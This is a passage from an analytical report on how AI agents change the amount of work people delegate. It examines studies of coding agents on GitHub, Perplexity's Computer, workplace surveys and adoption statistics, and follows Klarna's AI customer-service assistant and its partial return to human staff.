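The sample also favours enthusiasts. About half the respondents answered a general invitation on the company's internal chat, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31 per cent response rate. Their answers were not anonymous, and they were telling their employer about its own product. Programmers can also misjudge their own speed. In an earlier trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, experienced developers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

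The survey's other answers give a rough idea of how much new work there was overall. Staff used Claude in about 59 per cent of their work, so the 27 per cent of that work that would not otherwise have been done was about 16 per cent of everything they did. They also reported getting 50 per cent more done, which would make a third of their output extra. If both figures are right, about half of the extra output was work that nobody would otherwise have done, and the rest would have been done eventually.

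A randomised trial would normally be the remedy for weak self-reports, but it is poorly suited to measuring work that would not have been done without AI. In METR's trials, developers submit tasks, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports selection problems, including in which tasks developers choose to submit. Developers have little reason to submit a task that is worth doing only with AI, because they might have to do it by hand. The trial then misses the tasks that make up the new-task margin.

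### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to see what happened to the extra code. A programmer saves changes there in small batches called commits, then opens a pull request so that colleagues can review the changes and merge them into the project. A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software.

The paper compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code in its usual form, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and deliver a finished pull request.

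Many developers use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same period would have included hidden users. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each person who took up a tool with someone who was similarly active exactly a year earlier. They also checked whether people take up new tools when they are busy. They estimated that a paid GitHub subscription without AI had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a non-AI programming tool, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23 per cent. Supervised agents raised commits by 109 per cent, far more than busy periods could plausibly explain.

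The increases became much smaller at each stage closer to the finished product:

| What increased | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | about 30% |

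The best-known comparison, 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases, slightly exaggerates the gap between the two. The commit figure includes commits by autonomous agents, but the release figure includes no effect from them because they can't publish releases themselves. The figures for supervised agents alone, 109 and 20 per cent, are a fairer comparison, and the increase in commits is still about five times the increase in releases. The effect on releases also varied by tool. It was 29 per cent for Claude Code and close to zero for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex, with wide margins of error.

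The release figures also leave out some new work, because they cover only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool. They exclude anyone who made a first release thanks to an agent, which would be a clear example of the new-task margin.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a version of the O-ring argument. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort, such as review. Suppose the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A while the human effort stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by the factor

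G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output compared with fresh effort, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results and give ρ = −3. With σ this low, extra code is of little use without extra review.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives a 54 per cent increase in files changed. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives 30 per cent more commits and 9 per cent more releases, close to the 10 per cent increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even an unlimited supply of free code would increase releases by only slightly more, between 9 and 10 per cent, because all the later stages would still need people.

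The close fit is not an independent test, since the two values were chosen to match these same results. The formula also assumes that nobody moves effort to the slow stages, though a team with too much code to review could assign more people to reviewing. The limit applies to a tool that only writes code. Agents did much better in the middle stages than the formula predicts, presumably because they also help prepare commits and pull requests. As agents take on more of the later stages, the shrinkage could become smaller.

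### What the added work is worth

If review is the bottleneck, some of the extra code may be valuable work waiting in a queue, like the unread contracts in the earlier example. But much of it may have little value. In the worked example, a 20-step task cost $42 by chat and $11.20 with an agent. People were already doing the tasks of that length worth more than $42 to them. The agent adds tasks worth between $11.20 and $42, so each is worth less than any of the old ones. Doubling the number of tasks would therefore not double the value, even if review were instant.

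App store data show roughly whether anybody uses the results. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

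Demirer and colleagues suggest that the added apps may be poor, or that people have not yet found them, but they can't tell which. Because so many new apps reach almost nobody, the researchers rule out a third possibility, that the same amount of use now goes to apps that suit people better.

That goes a little too far, because if the share of apps that find an audience falls from 21 to 14 per cent while the total grows by half, the number that find one stays the same. Apple's total had at least doubled by April 2026, so some of the added apps may well have won users from others. Ratings are also a poor guide to software that somebody wrote for one household, and the study doesn't cover companies' internal software, such as the dashboards and papercut fixes at Anthropic.

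Anthropic's own measure of value, by contrast, is too high for work that nobody would have paid a freelancer to do. Anthropic estimates that the average Claude Code session became 27 per cent more valuable between October 2025 and April 2026, but it bases this on what a freelancer would charge for the work. A task that is worth $30 to the user but would cost $42 to hire out is therefore counted as $42.

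Merged pull requests are better evidence of useful work, because someone has accepted the changes. In an earlier study, Sarkar found that companies merged 39 per cent more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. According to the trade publication LeadDev, developers did not have to fix or reverse changes more often. The result is less reliable than the GitHub figures because it comes from 24 organisations. It also does not separate new tasks from old ones done faster.

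*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. Complex code is harder to change, and the people who have to change it may not be the ones who asked the agent to write it.

Agents also create some of the new work. In the study of 500 companies, messages per user rose by 44 per cent between July 2025 and March 2026. Requests about documentation rose by 62 per cent and code review by 51 per cent, while work on the appearance of software rose by only 15 per cent. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that the growing amount of machine-written code needs more documenting, explaining and reviewing. A programmer who asks an agent to review another agent's code is delegating a new task, but the need for it was created by the earlier delegation. Such work is closer to supply-induced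 demand than fixing a backlog of old bugs is.

Melas-Kyriazi calls the overall increase "Jevons-like". Messages about complex tasks rose by 68 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for simple ones. But the study compares the same companies before and after better models arrived, so it can't separate the models' effect from other changes over the same period. It also examines the response to better models, not to lower prices.

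## General-purpose agents in office work

Researchers can count programmers' commits and releases, but most office work leaves no public record. The most detailed evidence on what office workers hand to agents comes from a company that sells an agent.

Perplexity released its agent, Computer, in February 2026. A user describes a result, such as a slide deck or a budget spreadsheet, and Computer searches the web, runs code, writes files and operates other programs to produce it. Perplexity's older product, Search, answers questions in text and cites its sources. Yang and colleagues, whose cost model appeared earlier in this report, compared how people used the two products between 27 February and 27 May 2026.

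By the end of that period, users had sent Computer 84 times as many queries as in its first week. This total is cumulative, so it would have reached about 13 times the first week's figure even if weekly use had not grown. Research and analysis made up 26 per cent of the queries, and creating documents and other files made up 19 per cent.

### The same request sent to both products

To hold the task constant, Yang and colleagues compared near-identical opening queries that the same person had sent to both products. They converted each opening query from 100,000 such users into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then kept pairs with a similarity score above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The queries in these pairs differed in little more than spacing and punctuation. The researchers then sampled 10,000 of the pairs, sent by 8,357 people.

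The averages given earlier were 26 minutes of machine work for Computer and 33 seconds for Search. Some very long sessions raise these averages, but the medians are also far apart, at nine minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. The comparison excludes Computer sessions in which the agent only looked things up, without taking an action such as running code or creating a file. Those sessions resemble searches, so including them would have narrowed the gap.

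The sessions also give some idea of how closely people supervised the agent. Computer asked for approval in 24 per cent of them and acted without asking in the rest. Users interrupted it in 3.7 per cent of sessions, about as often as they interrupted Search, although Computer ran for far longer. Yang and colleagues think this shows trust, but as with Claude Code, some users may not have been watching. Several of the 25 users they interviewed described starting a job and then doing something else.

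Users' checking didn't grow in proportion to the machine's work either. In 1,000 pairs of sessions in which both continued past the opening request, users asked for a revision or a check in 24.6 per cent of their later messages to Computer and 23.6 per cent of those to Search. They may also have checked the results by reading them, which their messages wouldn't show.

### From 269 minutes to 36

Yang and colleagues estimate that these tasks would take a person an average of 269 minutes with only Search and 36 minutes with Computer. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of machine work and the ten minutes of oversight they assume for every task.

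The 269 minutes are the sum of the times a person was assumed to need for each action Computer took, such as five minutes to run a command or ten to edit a file. Looking things up counted as zero, because Search could do that.

This method can count an agent's mistakes as time saved. Suppose Computer writes a script that fails when run, and needs four rounds of editing and rerunning to fix it. Each round adds 15 minutes to the estimated human time, or an hour in all, though a person might have fixed the script in one round.

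Two other estimates favour the agent. A language model given only the text of each request estimated the human time at 227 minutes. Interviewed users who gave figures reported a median speed-up of about 25 times, although they were active users describing work they had chosen to give to Computer. Yang and colleagues also calculate that Computer would still be faster if they had overstated the time per action sevenfold. Computer therefore probably saves time on these tasks, but the figure of 269 minutes is very rough.

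A bigger problem is that nobody observed what people did after using Search. Some may have spent four and a half hours finishing the job by hand, in which case Computer saved them nearly four hours on a task they were already doing (the existing-task margin). Others may have read the answer and given up because the rest of the job was too much work. For them, Computer saved no time and added a task that would otherwise have gone undone (the new-task margin). Nobody can tell from the matched sessions how large either group was.

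The pairs may also over-represent tasks that suit an agent. Few people have a reason to send the same request twice, but they might if the answer from Search wasn't enough.

### Work outside the user's occupation

To see whether people used Computer for a wider range of work, Yang and colleagues sorted 8,000 users into eight broad occupations, with 1,000 in each. On average, 59 per cent of Computer queries fell outside the user's own occupation, compared with 50 per cent of the same people's searches. The gap was 19 percentage points for people in management and 13 for those in digital technology, but only two for those in public service and one for those in finance.

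The researchers inferred each person's occupation from the topic that person searched for most often, which makes searches look closer to the occupation than they really are. Suppose a woman divides her work equally between finance and marketing, and sends three random requests to search and three to Computer. At least two of her three searches will be in the same field, which the researchers would take as her occupation. On average, 25 per cent of her searches would fall outside that field, compared with 50 per cent of her Computer queries, even though she uses both products for the same mixture of work.

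This effect shrinks as people search more. With 101 searches, the false gap in the example would be about four points instead of 25. Yang and colleagues used all of each person's searches over three months, so chance may explain little of the result for heavy users.

However, more searches would not help if people use Search mainly at home. A programmer who searches for advice about her children's illnesses and uses Computer to write code would count as a healthcare worker, and all her programming would count as work outside her occupation. Half of people's searches fell outside their supposed occupation, which suggests that the label was often a poor guide to their jobs.

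Yang and colleagues also used different methods to assign the two sets of queries to occupations. They matched each search to an occupation by its topic, using a fixed list, but had a language model read each Computer query and choose an occupation directly. The two methods could assign the same request to different occupations. Running both on the 10,000 matched pairs would have shown how often this happens, but the paper does not report such a test.

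Sorting requests without knowing the person's job causes problems elsewhere too. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyse data for a research project. In the US government's list of occupational tasks, this belongs under research, which is part of a professor's job. A classifier given only the request may label it data analysis, which the list assigns to other occupations. OpenAI's classifier put more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT messages under editing written material, although only 2.4 per cent of American workers are in occupations for which editing is a listed task.

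The same kind of error might help explain why managers had the largest gap. A manager who asks Computer for a budget and a sales presentation may appear to be doing finance and marketing, but preparing both is an ordinary part of running a department.

### Tasks missing from the searches

Yang and colleagues sampled one Computer query and one search from each of 5,000 people. They report that 23 per cent of the Computer queries involved at least one task that appeared in none of the sampled searches. This is not direct evidence of new work, because they did not compare each person's Computer queries with that person's search history. Someone could have searched for help with a task every day, and it would still count as new if their sampled search was about something else and nobody else's covered it.

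The pool of searches was also too small to cover every possible task. The US government lists 18,796 task descriptions, and a language model assigned an average of 2.38 of them to each search, for a total of 11,900 assignments. Even if no two searches had shared a task, more than a third of the descriptions would have been missing. Computer queries had more chances to match a missing description, because the model assigned each of them 3.81 descriptions on average.

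A second random sample of searches would therefore also contain some tasks missing from the first. The share of searches with such a task would be the right baseline for the 23 per cent, but Yang and colleagues do not report it. When they repeat the comparison with broader categories, the share of Computer queries that include a task missing from the searches falls to 5 per cent with 2,087 categories and to under 1 per cent with 332.

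Some of the difference is surely real. The missing tasks were mostly software development, writing manuals and other documentation, and making charts. The researchers again kept only Computer queries that led to an action, which makes such work more common in the sample. But even without that filter, people would probably ask for more charts from a product that can draw them than from one that mainly answers questions.

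A task that is absent from someone's searches may still have been getting done, since a person who needs a chart can open a spreadsheet program or ask a colleague. In the interviews, some users said Computer had replaced work they would otherwise have bought from outside specialists. Others said it handled work they used to neglect, such as full inboxes and unpaid invoices. The neglected work is a better example of the new-task margin, but the paper does not report how common it was.

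There are more general reasons for caution. The early adopters were disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers. Jerry Ma, a co-author, works for Perplexity, which benefits if its product seems to open up new kinds of work. To protect users' privacy, no analyst saw the original queries, so nobody could check the language model's classifications against them by hand.

### Work that used to go to a person

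Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, which the research group ran with the polling company Ipsos. The survey covered ten common office tasks. Twenty per cent of respondents said AI now did most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1 per cent, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7 per cent.

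The sample is far more representative than Perplexity's users because Ipsos recruits its panel from random addresses. But the figure covers AI of every kind, not only agents. The question also asked about teams, so several people may have reported the same change.

An agent's log shows growth even when the agent is only taking over work that someone else used to do, so the survey gives good reason to doubt that the unfamiliar work in Perplexity's data was mostly new. But the survey can't show how much new work there is, because it covered only tasks that people used to hand over.

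Moving work from a person to an AI can also increase the amount of work requested. People in an office with one data analyst may send her only a few requests a week because they know she is busy. If they start asking an AI instead, they may request ten times as many analyses, including some they would not have bothered her with. Consistent with this, the survey found that about one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before. Epoch AI suggests that some people may be doing more of the task or doing it better. They might equally be struggling with the software.

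People in the survey made little or no change to 66 per cent of what AI produced. Epoch AI points out that this figure does not measure quality, since people may accept poor work if they don't check it.

### How use spreads between tasks

The survey by Bick and colleagues shows how people who adopt a tool for one purpose can come to use it for others. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. The type of task explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in use. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44 per cent, so some people use AI for far more of their work than others.

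One explanation is that people who learn to use AI for one task find it easier to use for the next. Another is that some people like new technology. To separate the two, Bick and colleagues predicted each worker's AI use from how often other people used it for the same tasks. People whose jobs include writing reports are more likely than others to take up AI, whether or not they like technology. The researchers could then check whether these people also used AI more for their other tasks.

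When a worker's use of AI on other tasks was 10 percentage points higher, their use of it on a given task was 5.4 to 7 points higher. Using AI at work also raised the chance of using it outside work by about 50 points, with a wide margin of error. In the cost model, this would mean that the fixed cost of a task falls once somebody has learned to use the tool.

The method would give misleading results if people who like AI tend to choose jobs with tasks that suit it. Bick and colleagues compared people within broad groups of occupations to reduce this problem. When they compared people in the same detailed occupation, too little variation remained for a reliable test. The workplace results also concern tasks people already did, so they show people using AI for more of their job, not the job itself growing.

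### A technology firm where jobs widened

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how jobs changed at an American technology company with about 200 employees. For eight months, Ye regularly watched people work and attended their meetings. She also conducted more than 40 interviews, asking what people now attempted that they would not have before. The company gave its staff broad access to AI tools but did not require anyone to use them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*).

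In an interview with Counts for the university, Ye said that people took on work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody might have attempted. Information Age reports that product managers began writing code and researchers took on engineering tasks. Work also spread into breaks and evenings because sending a prompt took little effort. Some employees ran several agents at once while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

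A product manager who writes code may be doing work that an engineer would otherwise do, like the tasks that changed hands in the Epoch AI survey. But as other staff took on programming, some engineers also gained a new task, helping these colleagues learn to program with AI.

The study also describes pressure that does not depend on price. People took on extra work because it was exciting, and then the extra work became what everyone expected. Ye sees a possible cycle in which higher output raises expectations, which lead people to take on still more. This resembles the earlier example of job applicants who all paid to have their applications polished because the others did, except that this cycle can start without anyone competing.

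Ranganathan and Ye's evidence bears more directly on the decision to delegate than Perplexity's, because Ye could ask people why they had taken something on. But it comes from one company, in an industry where people like new tools, and the research is unfinished. The study had no comparison group, and asking people what they do now that they would not have done before encourages them to think of examples. The published accounts give no count of the new tasks and do not separate them from work that moved between colleagues.

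### What workers want automated

People may also have wanted to hand over some of this work long before agents could do it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they already did on a computer. Workers rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do the task completely. They first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their jobs.

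The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks. Interest was moderate, since a 3 meant "moderately" and only 7 per cent of tasks reached 4. When people gave a rating of 3 or more, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69 per cent of cases). They also mentioned repetitive tasks (47 per cent) and stress (26 per cent).

Some demand for delegation was unmet in early 2025, and agents that meet it are serving a wish that already existed. But the most common reason for wanting to delegate suggests that people planned to fill the time they saved with other work. In the cost model, too, savings on existing tasks can go toward new ones.

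Workers who wanted a task automated did not necessarily use AI for it. Shao and colleagues compared their results with conversations on Anthropic's Claude from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use. Some of these occupations may employ few people, in which case the comparison exaggerates the mismatch. Distrust may also explain part of the gap. When asked how they imagined using AI at work, 28 per cent of workers expressed worries or negative feelings, most often about its accuracy and reliability.

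The survey's main limitation here is that it lists only tasks people already do, so it can't show whether they would want an agent to do something that has never been part of anyone's job.

### How many firms use agents

Official statistics mostly count firms that use any kind of AI. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that an average of about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees recently used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50.

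Changes in the Census Bureau's questions make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Statistics Canada, whose figures cover a longer period, found that 19.2 per cent of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the year before its survey in the second quarter of 2026, up from 6.1 per cent two years earlier.

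Other surveys give much higher numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists figures from 18 to 78 per cent in a note comparing estimates from late 2025. The lowest counts every firm equally, while the highest gives larger employers more weight and comes from a different survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of the executives' firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

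An adoption rate counts a firm once, whether it uses AI for one task or fifty. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) asked American firms how widely they used it. Of those that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66 per cent said it only assisted with people's tasks. At most about a third could therefore have used it to create new tasks, and that third includes firms that only replaced old ones. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but they were only around 10 per cent of those contacted.

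Few figures cover agents specifically. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16 per cent of British businesses used AI and that 7 per cent of those used agents, or about 1 per cent of all businesses. That estimate may already be too low. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports a newer official survey of businesses with at least ten employees, in which AI use rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent.

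Firms using AI in that newer survey had an average of only 1.6 kinds of AI technology, and the ONS, Britain's statistics office, says this number has changed little since 2023. The steady average doesn't necessarily mean that firms are not finding further uses for AI, because a firm can use one chatbot for many tasks, and new adopters with a single tool would hold the average down even if older adopters were adding more.

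Agents are also becoming harder to count separately from chatbots. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI, reports that use of the company's agent, Codex, grew sharply in the first half of 2026 but remained far less widespread than use of ChatGPT. But in one week in June, 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, compared with 60.3 per cent of Codex turns. An office that already pays for a chatbot may therefore start using an agent without buying anything new, and the person who fills in the government's survey may not know that it has.

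## Klarna's customer service: delegation extended and partly withdrawn

Adoption surveys record firms that start using AI, but they usually miss firms that later give some of the work back to people. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, is the best-known example. Its customer service assistant is an AI agent because it can arrange refunds and returns as well as answer questions.

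### What Klarna announced in 2024

Klarna (2024) announced in a press release on 27 February that the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, reduced repeat inquiries by 25 per cent and cut the time customers needed from 11 minutes to less than two. The company expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

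The assistant handled cancellations, disputes and incorrect invoices, and told customers what they owed and how much they could spend. Customers could still choose a live agent, so Klarna never formally withdrew access to human agents.

Klarna did not explain how it arrived at 700. Each of those 700 people would have had to handle about 3,300 conversations in the month, or roughly 156 every working day. At 11 minutes each, that is nearly 29 hours of conversation a day. The figure is possible, because human agents can answer several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting, but outsiders can't check it.

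The announcement also doesn't show how many of the conversations were new, because Klarna gave no figure for the number of chats before the launch. The assistant worked around the clock in more than 35 languages, and Klarna claimed a "massive improvement" in communication with immigrants and expats. Some of these customers may have asked questions they wouldn't have tried to ask in a second language, and those conversations would count as new tasks.

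The evidence on savings is better. Klarna's customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to an analysis of its stock market prospectus by Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter. Costs fell by 16 per cent in the year before the assistant arrived and by 15 per cent in the year after. The existing trend could explain the second fall without AI. But the first cuts may have been the easiest, and costs might have stopped falling without the assistant.

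Klarna had good reason to publicise the larger claims. According to Fortune (2024), which described it as OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", the company had begun 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock market listing. The announcement also helped OpenAI, whose page for other business customers, *Klarna*, repeats the figures.

Klarna also paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its use of AI. Fortune reported that the assistant's apparent success had changed hiring across the company, with engineers the main exception. Success with refund chats is weak evidence that AI can replace people in other departments.

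### The retreat of 2025

In May 2025, about 15 months after the announcement, Klarna chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* also quotes him as saying it was critical to be clear to customers that "there will be always a human if you want".

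The change in staffing was smaller than this suggests. Klarna was testing what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup", in which people log in and work remotely. He hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna already used through outside suppliers, so the total number of people answering customers might not have risen. The finance blogger Skinner (2025) reports that Klarna was still reducing its own staff by not replacing people who left, and hiring the new agents only as freelancers.

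Within weeks Siemiatkowski corrected the impression he had given, saying that Klarna was not backing away from AI (March, 2025, *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). In June he told a London audience that "two things can be true at the same time". *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) describes him as now presenting human help as a premium service. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of a human for anyone who wants one, unless VIP customers get better service than others.

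It is also unclear how quality could have fallen if customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. The average score may have hidden poor results on difficult chats. Suppose human agents score 4.4 out of 5 on every kind of chat, while the assistant scores 4.5 on simple chats, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and 3.5 on the rest. The assistant also averages 4.4, although customers with difficult problems are much less satisfied. Satisfaction may also have fallen after the first month. Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the decline in quality, so the "lower quality" of 2025, like the success of 2024, is a company claim.

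The retreat may also have been good publicity. Klarna was preparing to list its shares, which it did in September 2025. In his letter in the prospectus, Siemiatkowski told investors that banking depends on trust, which he called "a distinctly human trait". A promise of human help fits that message, just as the claim about the work of 700 agents fits a message about efficiency. He could have believed both statements even if he had a commercial reason to make them.

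### What Klarna kept and extended

In November 2025, two months after the listing, Siemiatkowski said the assistant now did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The figures appear in *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), the payroll association GPA's summary of a Yahoo report.

That is 22 per cent more work than the original 700. But the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 20 per cent in 2025 alone, after adjusting for currencies and the sale of a business, and more purchases normally lead to more questions. The assistant could therefore have done more work while its share of the total stayed the same or fell. An updated version of Klarna's original two-thirds figure would be more useful than the number of agents.

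In February 2026 Klarna reported that it had 49 per cent fewer employees than at the end of 2022, and credited AI. This figure is weak evidence about customer service, because agents employed by outside suppliers presumably don't count as Klarna's staff. The period it covers also began more than a year before the assistant existed.

According to Klarna's *Annual report* for 2025, customers can now take questions and complaints to the AI assistant at any hour. If it can't solve the problem, they can ask for a human agent or request a callback. Most people who use the chat still deal with the AI first.

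Klarna has also given AI a job that probably nobody did before. In 2025 it opened an "AI CEO Hotline", where customers, including those unhappy with the company's AI, can talk to an AI modelled on Siemiatkowski. Language models analyse the conversations and recommend what Klarna should do. No chief executive could take all those calls, so this looks like the new-task margin.

On 17 November 2026 Klarna announced a new assistant that customers will use through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) says the assistant will find a product at the best price, buy it, and handle returns and bookings. Customers would otherwise do these errands themselves, whereas Klarna's earlier assistant took over work from its customer service agents. So far only a small group of early users has access, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a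 Small Group* (2026).

Klarna gave AI more cases and a wider set of tasks, but partly reversed the third kind of expansion, the removal of people. Language models were getting better and many were getting cheaper, so AI had not become too expensive or less capable. Something else made Klarna want people again, so availability alone doesn't determine how much a company delegates. Delegation still grew overall, by Klarna's own count.

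### Customers who can leave

Siemiatkowski mentioned quality and the brand in his explanation, and Klarna has ways of noticing problems with both. After a chat or call, it asks customers whether their problem was resolved and how satisfied they were. It also records every complaint, classifies the cause and produces monthly reports. Customers who remain dissatisfied can go to an ombudsman in the European Union or an adjudicator in Britain. It is therefore plausible that complaints influenced the decision, but Siemiatkowski did not say they did.

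Poor service matters to Klarna because customers can leave. Suppose a chat costs $5 with a person and $1 with AI, and each customer is worth $500 in future profit. If the AI's worse answers lead one extra customer in 100 to leave, Klarna saves $4 per chat but loses an average of $5, so it would do better with people. Even if the AI were free, the savings would only cover the loss. But if better answers reduced the departures to one extra customer in 500, the average loss would be $1 per chat, and AI would be cheaper overall.

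Most companies would give AI the simple questions, where few customers are at risk, and keep people for the others. Klarna describes roughly this arrangement.

In the earlier example of harm to outsiders, the agent's user had no reason to care about the damage, but here the company pays for part of it when a customer leaves. A government agency saves the same $4 and loses nothing if its clients cannot go elsewhere. People who received Robodebt notices could not move to another welfare department, and the government took more than four years to stop relying on averaged income, compared with Klarna's 15 months. The harm was also far greater in Australia, so the ability to leave is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it gave Klarna a reason to act before a court forced it to.

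Customers can leave Klarna unusually easily because its loans last about 40 days on average. Most can repay what they owe within weeks and choose another way to pay next time. A bank that holds someone's mortgage can provide worse service for longer before losing that customer.

Siemiatkowski expects it to become easier for customers everywhere to switch providers. On the November 2025 earnings call, he told investors that AI agents would move people's data and preferences between providers, and that companies would no longer be able to lock customers in (Klarna, 2025). "Trust is the new oil," he said. If he is right, cheaper agents will also strengthen one of the limits on delegation, the risk of losing customers, because a customer's agent could find a better provider after a single bad answer. But this was a forecast, and he was promoting a company that hopes to win customers from older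 banks.

The threat of losing customers pushes Klarna to fix only the errors that customers notice, and someone who misses a payment after bad advice may blame themselves. Such a mistake can bring in money at first, since consumer fees, mainly for late payment, made up about 12 per cent of Klarna's revenue in 2024. The threat also does little for workers. The freelance arrangement gave customers more access to people but put those workers on worse terms of employment, according to Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

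There is also no good evidence that many customers left. Klarna claimed 150 million active users in February 2024 and 118 million active consumers at the end of 2025. But it sold its checkout business in between and may have changed how it counts, so the fall can't be attributed to bad service. Siemiatkowski may have acted on the risk of losing customers before any losses appeared in the figures.

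### Other companies that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a decision to cut 45 jobs after it introduced an AI system to answer customers. Huxiu reports that calls to staff rose, although the bank had expected them to fall. Some customers may have called again because the AI had not solved their problem, or the bank may have been busier. Either way, the bank soon saw the extra work in its own call volumes.

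IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists quality control at Ford as another example. A car company has a strong reason to reverse a mistake there, since it may have to pay for defects that its checks miss.

Two surveys suggest that such reversals are common, though their estimates differ. Careerminds, which helps companies and workers through layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs during the previous year. Of the companies that had cut jobs because of AI, about 36 per cent had since refilled more than half of those jobs, and another 33 per cent had refilled between a quarter and a half. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32 per cent of companies that had cut jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Both firms sell services connected with hiring or layoffs.

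About 55 per cent of respondents told Careerminds that the cuts had not been worthwhile because AI needed more human supervision than they had expected. This fits the cost model well, since those companies had underestimated the cost of verification.

Rehiring does not always mean that AI failed, however. Syndio, an American company that makes software for decisions about pay, cut staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the age of AI. Some of the people it had most wanted to keep also resigned over the following months, and in August it rehired an economist it had laid off. The cuts had damaged the company, but Huxiu does not blame the quality of any AI system in its account.

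### How many agent projects companies abandon

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. The deadline is still a year away, and no known count of cancellations shows whether the forecast is on track. The surveys of rehiring don't show this either, because a company can bring people back and keep its agent, as Klarna did.

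The nearest figure comes from an older IBM survey of AI projects of every kind, which Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. Only about one in four projects had delivered the promised return, and companies had expanded even fewer across the business. Projects that fell short were not necessarily cancelled, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

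Even an accurate cancellation rate would be a poor measure of delegation. Suppose a company tries ten agents that each handle 1,000 tasks a month, then cancels four and expands the other six to 3,000 tasks each. Gartner's forecast would be almost exactly right for that company, yet it would be delegating 18,000 tasks a month, up from 10,000.
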